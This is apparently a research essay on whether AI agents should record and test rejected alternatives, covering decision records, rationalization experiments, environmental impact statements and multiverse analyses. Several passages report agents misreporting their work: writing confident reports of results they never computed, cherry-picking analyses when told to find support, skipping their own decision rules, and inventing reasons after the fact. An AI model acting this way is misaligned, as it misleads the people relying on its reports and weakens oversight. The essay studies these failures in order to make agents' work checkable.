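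Some lists of options come with the template. The first ADR in a project that adopts MADR is often about adopting MADR. JabRef's, *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, lists five options: MADR, Nygard's template, a third format called Y-statements, "other templates", and no format at all. SAIF's record of the same name (2025) lists the same five in nearly the same words, with a different version number. Flashpack's (2022) adds a sixth, a modified MADR, which the team chose. These teams may have compared the formats, but a reader can't tell whether they did from a list that other organisations also have.

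People who use ADRs tend to like them. For *Introducing Architecture Decision Records in Practice*, researchers interviewed seven people at a company with poor documentation, introduced ADRs and observed the results for three months. The records helped people pass on knowledge and decide what to document, but did not help with problems specific to distributed systems. These results are encouraging for ADRs in general, but they do not isolate the value of recording rejected alternatives.

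*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. It had 33 software engineering students document two decisions a week apart, one with Nygard's template and the other with MADR. Nygard's scored higher, with a median of about 0.8 to MADR's 0.7. However, the score mostly reflects how quickly the students finished, how often they looked at the instructions, how objective they found the template and whether they would recommend it. Both decisions had already come up in class. The experiment therefore measured the effort of writing MADR's extra sections, and nobody had to use the finished records. In their comments, students said that MADR explained the reasons better and was the better choice for large projects or a presentation to leadership.

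AI removes much of that writing effort, but its records need checking. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that drafts ADRs from meeting transcripts. Senior developers found 23 architectural decisions in five transcripts, and the system's 17 records covered about 18 of them. The system sometimes recorded tentative talk as an accepted decision. In one case it listed Lambda, Amazon's service for running code on demand, as a rejected alternative when the group had not settled the matter. Anyone who reads that record later will think the team ruled Lambda out.

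The reasons in such records are also hard to grade. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) compared language models' arguments with those of human experts. Simple matching would have penalized a model for any sound argument the expert had not thought of, so the researchers added a separate category for arguments that differ from the expert's but are still valid. Scoring an agent's list of rejected alternatives against a reference answer would raise the same problem.

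### Whether coding agents benefit

Past decisions could also go into a coding agent's context file, a file of standing instructions usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help four coding agents complete real programming tasks. The tasks included 300 from an established benchmark and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files.

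Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference to the share of tasks the agents solved. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4% on average, and files written by AI lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. The AI-written files also increased the cost, by 20% and 23%. The agents did act on the files. They used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost. But the overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files any sooner.

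These results are a warning against adding background for its own sake, but they are less relevant to rejected alternatives. An overview of a repository's layout saves an agent little because the agent can find the layout by looking, which isn't true of a rejected option. Gloaguen and colleagues also scored the agents on whether their code passed tests, and code that reverses an old decision may pass every test. They removed the Git history from the new tasks, so the experiment has no bearing on Lore.

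Studies that score agents on following a team's design find large benefits. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that received only a list of required features built a working system with no particular architecture. Guidance on the architecture raised the average quality score from 5.08 to 8.42. Part of that gain is automatic, because the score includes adherence to an architecture that the first agent was never given. Still, the *Context-Augmented Code Generation* trial shows the same pattern, and a team that wants an agent to respect its past decisions evidently has to write them down. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in real projects followed context files more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never.

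### When agents follow the record too closely

An agent that does follow old decisions may follow them too closely, which is Nygard's blind acceptance again. Nobody seems to have tested this with ADRs, but *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it. A coding agent worked through earlier tasks from a repository in chronological order while one of five memory systems recorded notes. The agent then received a new task from the same repository, along with those notes.

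The notes helped with hard tasks, of which the agent solved 35.3% without any memory and up to 42.6% with it. But they also caused failures on tasks that the agent could otherwise do. On 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, the researchers found 115 failed runs in which the notes had visibly misled it, about 3% of roughly 3,400 runs. The agent tended to treat an old solution as the answer without checking whether it still applied, and sometimes persisted despite evidence that the old approach was wrong. Notes from related tasks could also mislead it, since they often relied on assumptions that did not hold for the new task.

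Chen and colleagues also gave the agent the full logs of its earlier work instead of notes, and it needed about a third fewer steps than with no memory. They attribute this to the failed attempts and test results that the logs preserve and the notes leave out, which is some support for recording dead ends. However, the logs gave the agent three to six times as much text to read on the hard tasks. When the researchers mixed in unrelated work, the logs also turned successes into failures more often, with the rate rising from 0.7% to 4.2% on tasks the agent could mostly do already.

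More capable agents may have less to gain from stored experience. *REM* (2026) found that stored experience that helped mid-level agents lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points. An agent that can work out a good approach itself has more to lose from copying an old one.

Chen and colleagues recommend that memory systems make clear when an old solution applies, and the same advice would suit a list of rejected alternatives. An entry that reads only "Patch rejected" could keep an agent from repairing the web shop's update years after the reason has gone. If the entry were "Patch rejected while the fault is unknown and the shop is losing 40 orders a day", the agent could check whether both conditions still hold before accepting the rejection.

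## The objection that such lists justify choices already made

A note such as "Patch rejected while the shop is losing 40 orders a day" helps the September developer only if the lost orders were the reason the agent rejected the patch. Suppose the agent undid the update because it always undoes updates, and worked out how many orders would be lost by waiting only when it had to fill in the record. The developer would then check a condition that had not affected the decision. Sceptics suspect that most lists of alternatives are like this. In their view, people usually decide first and find reasons afterwards, and requiring alternatives only makes them find more reasons.

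### People who misreport their own choices

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes a mock consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked why they had chosen a pair, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether position could have had an effect.

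In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs and later had to name things such as a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean-moon" to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

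Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a choice often name a plausible cause without consulting any memory of how they chose. Such explanations are right when the real cause is also an obvious one, but they miss odd causes, such as an item's position on a table. In a 1931 experiment by Maier that fits this account, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, people typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Those who had earlier seen a different, useless hint all credited that one.

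Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to defend choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the pairs used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected face. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when suspicions reported later are included. Those who noticed nothing mostly explained their "choice" without difficulty, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

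These experiments show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often this happens in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be mistaken, although they add that they were bad at predicting which situations these would be. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to report. The choices in these experiments were also trivial, whereas someone who picks a supplier after a month of meetings has notes to consult.

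Still, a judgment call resembles the choice at the stocking table in one respect, since the evidence doesn't settle it and something else has to. Nesta's agent, which estimated one kind of effect in R and another in Python, could no doubt have offered a statistical reason for either. Researchers have separately tested whether AI models' explanations go wrong in this way.

### Why the timing of the requirement matters

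If people invent reasons to defend a choice, asking for the reasons before they choose may help. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgments to others, and separated those who learn this before forming an opinion from those who learn it afterwards. People who learn it beforehand may try to anticipate objections and can still change their minds, while those who have already committed themselves mostly look for arguments that they were right.

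Even early notice helps only under narrow conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people must feel answerable to an audience they respect, not know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested several of these conditions together. They asked 325 people for their positions on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their positions to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Everyone also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, either before or after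 stating a position. The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far the writer recognised different sides of the issue and connected them.

| Expected audience | Complexity when people wrote before taking a position | Complexity when they wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
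| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves. The difference between 2.05 and 1.39 came from whether they set out their thoughts before or after committing themselves. A standing instruction to include rejected alternatives in the report gives an agent the same early notice, but an agent that composes the list while writing the report has already made its choice. If agents behave like these participants, the manager of the web shop should ask for the list before the recommendation.

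The same experiment is a reason for the manager not to say which fix they prefer. People who wrote their thoughts first then gave their position on a seven-point scale, where higher is more liberal. The average was 4.80 among those who expected anonymity, 5.49 among those who expected a liberal audience, and 4.37 among those who expected a conservative one.

The benefit was modest, though. A score of 2.05 is well short of the 3 that the researchers gave to someone who saw two sides of capital punishment without connecting them. Complex thinking can also be inaccurate. In *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), 160 students made predictions, such as a fellow student's grades from the hours he studied. Irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis, weakened the predictions students drew from the useful evidence, more so among those who expected to justify themselves. An agent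 under similar pressure might give some weight to the web shop's rising sales in the month before the update, even though they were equally likely under both explanations.

Even a list that an agent writes before its final choice may already favour the leading option. INFORMS's *ACCOUNTABILITY KEEPS DECISIONS MORE HONEST –SOMETIMES– SAYS STUDY OF TWO PROFESSIONS* (2000) reports research by J. Edward Russo and others on auditors and salespeople. While still deciding, the professionals distorted new information to favour whichever option was ahead. Holding them accountable reduced the distortion to a limited extent among the salespeople, but not among the auditors.

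### Fifty years of environmental impact statements

The longest-running test of compulsory lists of alternatives is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969. It requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement, including a discussion of alternatives, before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The regulations under the act described the comparison of alternatives as the "heart" of the process.

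As early as 1976, Randolph and Ortolano argued in *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives* that agencies would come up with environmentally sensible alternatives only if they considered the environment in their earliest planning decisions. The impact statement comes relatively late in planning, when an agency may already have spent years on one design. To prevent this, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Context* says that planners should consider alternatives before making major commitments to a particular design.

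Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, argued that the alternatives agencies analyze often reflect their own agendas and their preference for the proposed action. Agencies may informally drop more environmentally sound options before the formal analysis starts, and the public is often consulted too late to influence the list. Even a careful comparison of the remaining options then doesn't help people who would have preferred one that was left out.

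Agencies can also exclude alternatives by the way they define the goal. *Federal Environmental Impact Statements* explains that an agency need not evaluate an alternative that fails to meet the project's declared "purpose and need". In its example, a 1991 court case about an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, the Federal Aviation Administration had described its goal as helping a cargo hub to open there. That ruled out other cities, and the agency studied in depth only the options of approving the expansion and doing nothing. The court accepted this. A manager can make the same mistake by accident, for example by asking an agent to "get the old checkout back safely", which gives it no reason to mention a patch.

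It is harder to tell whether the statements change decisions, because nobody can observe what an agency would have decided without NEPA. Kaiser (2006), in *The national environmental policy act's influence on USDA forest service decision-making, 1974–1996*, studied this using the Forest Service's timber harvest plans. Stern and Mortimer (2009), in *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies*, summarise Kaiser's finding that public involvement made the Forest Service put more effort into explaining its decisions but had relatively little effect on the decisions themselves, which is close to what the sceptics would predict.

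Stern and Mortimer interviewed 25 people at four agencies. Some thought of the NEPA process and the decision as the same thing, while others considered them entirely separate. The second view isn't surprising, since the team that writes the statement typically does not include the official who decides. But the sample was small, and the case studies that Stern and Mortimer cite conflict. In one, the process led directly to a change in Forest Service policy, while in another, a similar process had almost no effect on a similar policy at the Bureau of Land Management.

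Some people who work on environmental assessment are more positive. The foreword to an international study from the International Association for Impact Assessment (1996) gives "a clear yes" to the question of whether assessment leads to better decisions, though its writer had helped to launch the study, so some caution is warranted. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) quote a critic's view that assessments become "decreasingly related to actual decisions", but they favour a broader test. A requirement to assess can change the attitudes of senior officials, an organisation's routines and the strategies of a project's opponents, even if a given statement changes nothing. Stern and Mortimer report little dispute that agencies hired people from a wider range of disciplines to write the statements. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, because writing lists doesn't bring them new colleagues.

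Stricter rules do not necessarily produce better lists. Minnesota's environmental law forbids a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible and prudent alternative exists. Yet *No Alternative* reports that analysis of alternatives has become rarer there. A developer who would lose the project by finding a good alternative has little incentive to look for one. An agent that gets a low rating whenever its user prefers a rejected option would similarly have little incentive to look for good alternatives.

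The federal rules have loosened. Amendments in 2023 kept the duty to discuss a reasonable range of alternatives, but limited these to feasible ones that meet the project's purpose and need, and set page limits for the statements. In 2025 the White House council responsible for the NEPA regulations withdrew them, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. The Supreme Court ruled the same year, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, that courts should defer substantially to agencies on a statement's scope and detail.

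Executive Order 12866, from 1993, sets a similar requirement for regulations. Agencies must assess the costs and benefits of feasible alternatives to their most significant rules and explain why the chosen rule is better. Critics often complain that agencies assign these regulatory impact analyses to economists after settling on a rule, when the economists' work can do little except support it.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe critics' fear that when an organisation judges people by their procedure rather than their results, the procedure will become a ritual and produce "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour. Their example of a system that judges procedure is the 2007 version of Directive 203, the US intelligence standard that calls for alternative analysis. They also warn that judging people only by results has faults, such as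 rewarding careless but lucky analysts.

### Four kinds of decorative list

A decorative list is one whose alternatives played no part in the choice and do not help a reader judge it. Such lists arise in several ways, which require different checks.

A list of weak alternatives chosen to be rejected is the easiest kind to spot. The web shop's agent could report that it rejected rebuilding the checkout from scratch, which would take three months, and closing the shop until the developers find the fault. Both statements may be true, but no sensible manager would have picked either option. A reader can test an alternative by asking when somebody would choose it. Somebody would obviously choose the patch if gift cards were worth more than a few days of lost orders, but it is hard to think of circumstances in which anyone would close the shop.

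A list can also leave out the strongest alternative. Perhaps the shop could run both checkouts at once, with the new one only for customers who want to pay by gift card. That would recover most of the lost orders today and let the gift-card promotion continue. If the agent compares only undoing and patching, its comparison may be fair and accurate but still miss the best option. A reader can notice the omission only by knowing something about the shop that the agent's text doesn't mention.

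An agent may also invent its reasons afterwards. Suppose it has a standing instruction to undo any update that comes just before a problem. The agent obeys, and later writes that it rejected the patch because patching would take three to five days. The delay is real, but the agent would have undone the update even if a patch took ten minutes. Like the tidied-up accounts that Parnas and Clements defended, the list still helps a manager who only has to fix today's checkout. But it would mislead a manager who expects the agent to patch the next fault if patching is quick.

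Finally, an agent can give true reasons that had no effect on its recommendation. Suppose it considered the loss of gift cards before recommending anything, and accurately reports that it found the loss acceptable. But it never looked up how many customers pay by gift card, and it would have made the same recommendation whatever the number. Many environmental statements may have the same problem, since biologists and engineers can do honest work on a decision that their findings could not change. The manager could ask what number would have changed the recommendation. The agent can invent a threshold too, but the manager can run the task again with a figure above it and see whether the recommendation changes.

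### How an inferior option can steer the reader

Weak rivals may do worse than waste the reader's time. Marketing researchers Huber, Payne and Puto showed in 1982 that adding an inferior option can change which of the good ones people choose. This is the decoy effect. Suppose the agent offers the manager these fixes:

| Option | Time until customers can pay normally | Gift cards |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the update | 1 hour | No |
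| Patch the update | 3 to 5 days | Yes |
| Restore last year's checkout | 1 day | No |

The first two options are a real trade-off between speed and gift cards. Restoring last year's checkout is slower than undoing the update and has no advantage over it, so nobody should choose it. But it is faster than the patch, so it is not clearly worse than the patch. In the experiments, an option like this moved people towards the one that beat it outright, which here is undoing the update. To push the manager towards the patch instead, the agent could replace the third row with a patch from an outside contractor that takes two weeks. That option keeps gift cards but is plainly worse than the developers' own patch.

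Under ordinary theories of choice, this should not happen. If 50 of 100 managers would undo the update when they have two options, adding a third might draw some of those 50 away, but it should not bring in any new ones. One explanation is that people find a hard trade-off uncomfortable and welcome an easy comparison that gives them a reason to choose. The effect often disappears when people look at pictures or handle the products. It appears most reliably when they compare options in a table of numbers, and agents write a lot of tables.

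An agent could produce a decoy without intending to steer its reader. The quickest way to invent a rejected alternative is to describe a slightly worse version of the chosen option, which makes the chosen option look better. Even a busy reader can guard against this by crossing out every option that another listed option matches or beats on all counts, then choosing from what remains. Crossing out last year's checkout leaves the manager with the original dilemma about gift cards, which is the decision they need to make.

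### What a poor list can still reveal

Even if the agent writes its list only to defend its choice, as the sceptics claim, a reader who knows the field may learn something from what is missing. The web shop's manager might remember an email from the card-payment company about technical trouble in early March. If the agent's list includes only the faulty update and the seasonal dip, the manager has good reason to think that the agent never checked the payment company. The short report names only the update, so the manager couldn't rule out that the agent had checked the company, cleared it and seen no need to mention it.

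This works better if the manager asks the agent to name every explanation it examined, including those it dismissed in a minute, since the names take up only a line or two. If the agent can choose the three most interesting, the manager can't tell whether it never thought of a missing explanation or left it out to keep the list short.

Environmental law offers some support for this reply. *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* examined ten years of federal appeals court decisions on challenges to agencies' alternatives, and described such litigation as increasing. Opponents could attack a missing or weak alternative because the agency had to publish its list, so even a statement written purely to justify a dam or a road gave them something specific to dispute. But these opponents were motivated and had lawyers and local knowledge. In the *Agentic Path Maps* study, only six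 of the 48 people with statistical training who reviewed AI-generated analyses named a specific alternative variable or model to try.

The reply may also be weaker for AI agents than for people. A junior analyst who doesn't understand online payments will probably write a thin list, and an experienced colleague will notice. A language model can draw on plenty of text about failing checkouts, so it can name the payment company, the season, the update and the order records, and give a sensible-sounding reason against each. The manager would see no gap in the list, even if the agent had not opened any payment logs.

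## The demand that alternatives be tried as well as named

An agent that never opened the payment logs can still write that it ruled out the card-payment company. Some people would therefore accept an alternative only if the entry points to work the agent did. Compare two entries the web shop's agent might write:

> I considered a problem at the card-payment company but judged it unlikely.

> I ruled out the card-payment company. It declined 2.1% of cards in the two weeks before the update and 2.2% in the two weeks after. The query and its output are at 10:42 in the trace.

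The manager has to take the first entry on trust but can check the second in a minute. If the trace has no query at 10:42, the agent has reported a query it didn't run, which is worse than an oversight. People are bad at reading whole traces, but they can manage one line.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, describe software for data analyses that separates the decisions in an agent's code from the rest of the code, then matches each decision to the sentences in the report that describe it. They tried it on 204 analyses by agents and 19 by human teams, using the same football data. A reader with only the reports could have recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. Even with the code and the report side by side, 7% to 9% of the decisions matched nothing in the report. A list of choices will therefore be more complete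 if someone builds it from the code than from the report.

### Twelve analyses instead of one

When the work is a data analysis, an agent can also run the alternatives. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues suggested this to human researchers in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). There are usually several reasonable ways to exclude, transform and code raw data. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs the analysis on every reasonable version of the data and reports all the results.

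Suppose the manager asks how much the update cost the shop. The agent has to decide how to treat outliers, which are unusual values that can distort a result. It also has to choose between counting orders and adding up revenue, and between a plain comparison with the two weeks before and one that subtracts last year's seasonal dip. Three outlier rules, two outcome measures and two comparison methods make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. With invented figures, the change after the update might be:

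| Outlier rule | Orders, plain comparison | Orders, minus last year's dip | Revenue, plain comparison | Revenue, minus last year's dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −18% | −14% | −5% | +1% |
| Drop the best and worst day of each fortnight | −17% | −13% | −10% | −4% |
| Drop orders of more than 100 items | −18% | −14% | −17% | −11% |

Suppose the agent reports only the first −18% and adds that it also considered revenue, a seasonal adjustment and two ways of excluding outliers. It has named everything that went into the other eleven analyses, but the manager still doesn't know that one of them shows a small rise.

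With all twelve results, the manager can see that the outlier rule hardly affects the orders figure but greatly changes the revenue figure. A few very large orders must have arrived after the update. The manager can then ask who placed them and whether they went through the checkout. Nobody who read only "−18%" could have asked about those orders, though this doesn't settle whether readers in general judge better when they see several results.

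### Many agents, one dataset

Bertran and colleagues found that their agents disagreed even after an auditor had removed the faulty runs. They also varied the agents' instructions. Some agents got neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was probably false, and some were told that it was true. Two more groups were told to search for the most supportive analysis they could defend, and the more extreme version of that instruction ended with "I DONT CARE HOW". The researchers tested each version with four models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the question about television news.

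Agents' conclusions changed modestly when they were told what to expect and much more when they were told to look for support. On the television question, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones. On the programming question it was 66 points higher. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. A careful reviewer might accept the remaining analyses, even though the agent had picked them for their results.

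The pilot runs also support the demand for links to the trace. Some agents wrote confident reports of results they had never computed, and others repeated the published football findings from memory. The auditor therefore read each run's full trace, not just its report.

Those models date from 2025. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested newer ones, running Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on GPT-5.5. The agents analyzed whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each set of instructions.

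With neutral instructions, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex produced 359, compared with 342 from 20 randomly drawn human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Only two of Claude Code's runs and three of Codex's concluded that immigration reduces support.

The researchers then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, but its estimates hardly changed. The share that pointed clearly in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Someone who read only Claude Code's conclusions would usually have got opposite answers under the two sets of instructions, even though the full set of estimates supported much the same view under both. This is a strong argument for making agents show the results of alternatives,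 although it rests on one question and one agent, since Codex declared the hypothesis supported in only five runs, up from three.

The choice of model matters too. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on stock-market data. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, and every agent on Opus 4.6 used another. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%.

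Even a large group of agents can all miss the same alternative. All 150 agents estimated the trend with the same basic method, and none tried a different approach that 58% of the human teams in an earlier study had used. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

Letting the agents see the five top-rated reports removed much of the disagreement within each type of measure, mainly because the agents copied what they saw. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A manager who asks five agents for a second opinion should therefore keep them from reading each other's work.

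### Ten published papers, rerun

Gao and Xiao used agents to run multiverse analyses of ten published studies. One agent listed the choices in a study, and another decided which options were valid before either had seen any results. A third agent ran the valid combinations, and a fourth checked the third's code. The analyses produced 1,755 estimates in total.

The reruns mostly found effects in the published direction, but these were often not statistically significant. One paper's main result stayed significant in 67% of the analyses, while for two papers no analysis gave a significant result in the published direction. The papers contained little or no discussion of many of the choices that mattered most. When authors had explained an important choice, the reruns often supported it, which is some evidence that choices with written reasons tend to be better.

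However, five of the ten papers contained a specific assurance that their own data did not support. One stated that a different way of calculating the uncertainty would not change the results, but under that method every main result lost statistical significance. Another stated that the results were similar without some of the groups studied, but leaving them out reduced the effect to about zero. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the true rate could be lower, but they came from a leading journal. An agent's remark that "the alternatives gave similar results" deserves no more trust than these assurances unless the agent shows the results.

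Counting the analyses that agree can also mislead. In one paper, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an apparent effect that predated the action supposed to have caused it.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

An agent can also test competing explanations and keep a record of each test. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for this purpose. For every hypothesis, the agent must log a statement, an observation that would test it, any earlier hypotheses it came from, and the probability that it is true, with a written reason. Whenever the agent adds evidence, it logs the type of evidence, whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive, and a revised probability with another reason. The software doesn't let anyone overwrite or delete an entry.

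The agent chooses the probabilities itself, but the software enforces two rules. First, a probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the entry stays in the log but the probability doesn't change. Second, the agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis any further, it marks the hypothesis as dormant and gives a reason.

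The web shop's three explanations show how this would work. Before the manager phoned the warehouse, the agent put faulty records at 73%, a broken checkout at 24% and a seasonal dip at 3%. The warehouse then reported sending fewer parcels. If the probability of that report was 0.05 with only the records at fault and 0.95 under either other explanation, faulty records would fall to 12% and a seasonal dip would rise to 10%. The agent could then mark both as refuted. The broken checkout would rise to 78%, just short of the threshold, so the agent would have to leave it open until it had more evidence, such as whether orders recovered once the shop undid the update.

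Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three questions about materials, each about which crystal structures a particular simulation model favours and why. In one run, the agent logged 16 hypotheses and closed all of them as supported, refuted or dormant. The logs also recorded dead ends that would be useful to a successor. On one question, a textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and a refined version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests and became part of the final answer.

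An agent without the protocol spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on revising its beliefs. This agent had no tool for recording beliefs, which weakens the contrast. The comparison covered only how the two agents worked, so it is not evidence that the protocol leads to better answers.

Worryingly, every hypothesis in the logs that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test its favourites severely enough. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support. The agent could merge hypotheses only if they had evidence or a verdict, so a high starting point may be justified. To tell which explanation is right, a reader would have to check whether each test could have gone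 against the hypothesis, rather than just count the tests.

The agent also certifies its own evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that an independent auditor could do this instead. They cite an analysis of other agents' traces, which found that the agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of cases. A weaker model may not keep the log at all. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

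### Objections to running everything

The most obvious objection is the cost and time involved. Gao and Xiao's reruns cost between $28 and $96 per paper and took a median of about three hours of agent time. That is very little compared with the human study behind their pilot, which took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work, but it is far too much for a question an agent can answer in ten minutes. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 analyses, and someone has to interpret the results.

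It isn't necessary to run every alternative. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, allows for computing only a sample of the plausible analyses. Gao and Xiao's agents proposed 138 to 266 options per paper but combined only the four to eight choices that seemed most important. In the football analyses, Balaji and colleagues found just 17 choices that were both common and seriously contested. It is hard to know in advance which choices those will be.

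A second objection is that poor alternatives can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that the method assumes its alternatives are equally reasonable, and ask what follows if some are not. Suppose the web shop's very large orders came from businesses that pay by invoice and never use the checkout. Those orders should be left out of an estimate of the damage to the checkout, and the −5% and +1% in the first row are wrong answers to the manager's question. A reader who gives all twelve results equal weight might conclude that the update did little harm.

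Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort options into those that are equivalent in principle, those that are not, and those whose equivalence is uncertain. When it is uncertain, they recommend treating the multiverse as exploratory. Gao and Xiao's screening agent similarly rejected 281 of 1,857 options and flagged 624 as questionable. But these decisions are also judgment calls. For one of the two papers with no supporting analyses, a second AI model chose a different significance test, under which 38% of the analyses supported the paper.

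Running many analyses also makes it easier to pick a convenient one. If the update had no effect and each of twelve independent analyses had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. But an agent that reports only its most striking result would still have more than a 5% chance of misleading its reader.

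Reporting every result removes this problem only if the analyses were chosen honestly. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that people can still slant a multiverse by adding or leaving out analyses, and it proposes having a crowd choose which ones to include. When an agent runs the analyses, a reader or a second agent can compare those in the report with those in the trace, provided the first agent cannot edit the trace. Bertran and colleagues also want people to publish the exact instructions they gave the agent, which is sensible given how much the instructions changed the conclusions.

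### When an alternative cannot be tried

The shop can't both undo the update and patch it on the same day to compare sales. Other actions are irreversible. If the agent suggests emailing every customer an apology and a discount code, it can't send the email to see what happens and then take it back.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended problems, which have no dataset to reanalyze and whose answers depend on how one frames the question and what one values. An agent can answer such a question several times under different assumptions, but the reader also needs to know which assumption produced which answer.

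When an agent can't try an action, it can instead state in advance what finding would reverse its choice. Suppose it recommends undoing an update, which would recover about 40 orders a day but remove gift cards until a patch is ready. Before looking up any gift-card figures, the agent could write that it would choose the patch if gift cards brought in more than 40 extra orders a day. A manager with a gift-card promotion starting in the morning can compare that number with the extra orders they expect from it. The trace shows whether the agent set the threshold before or after it saw the figures.

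The study by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that a rule for when to declare a hypothesis supported helps only if someone enforces it. Many of Claude Code's plans included such a rule, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support, while two of the nine without one did.

When the instructions asked for supporting results, 18 of the 20 runs declared support. Twelve of the plans had no rule, and at least ten of those runs declared support. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly avoided rules instead of loosening them. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule also declared support. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten under neutral instructions.

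It is safer for someone other than the agent to apply the rule. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent sets the significance test before any estimates exist, and a script written by another agent applies it to every result. The web shop's manager can do the same by asking the agent for its threshold before personally looking up the gift-card orders.

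## Does working through alternatives improve the judgment?

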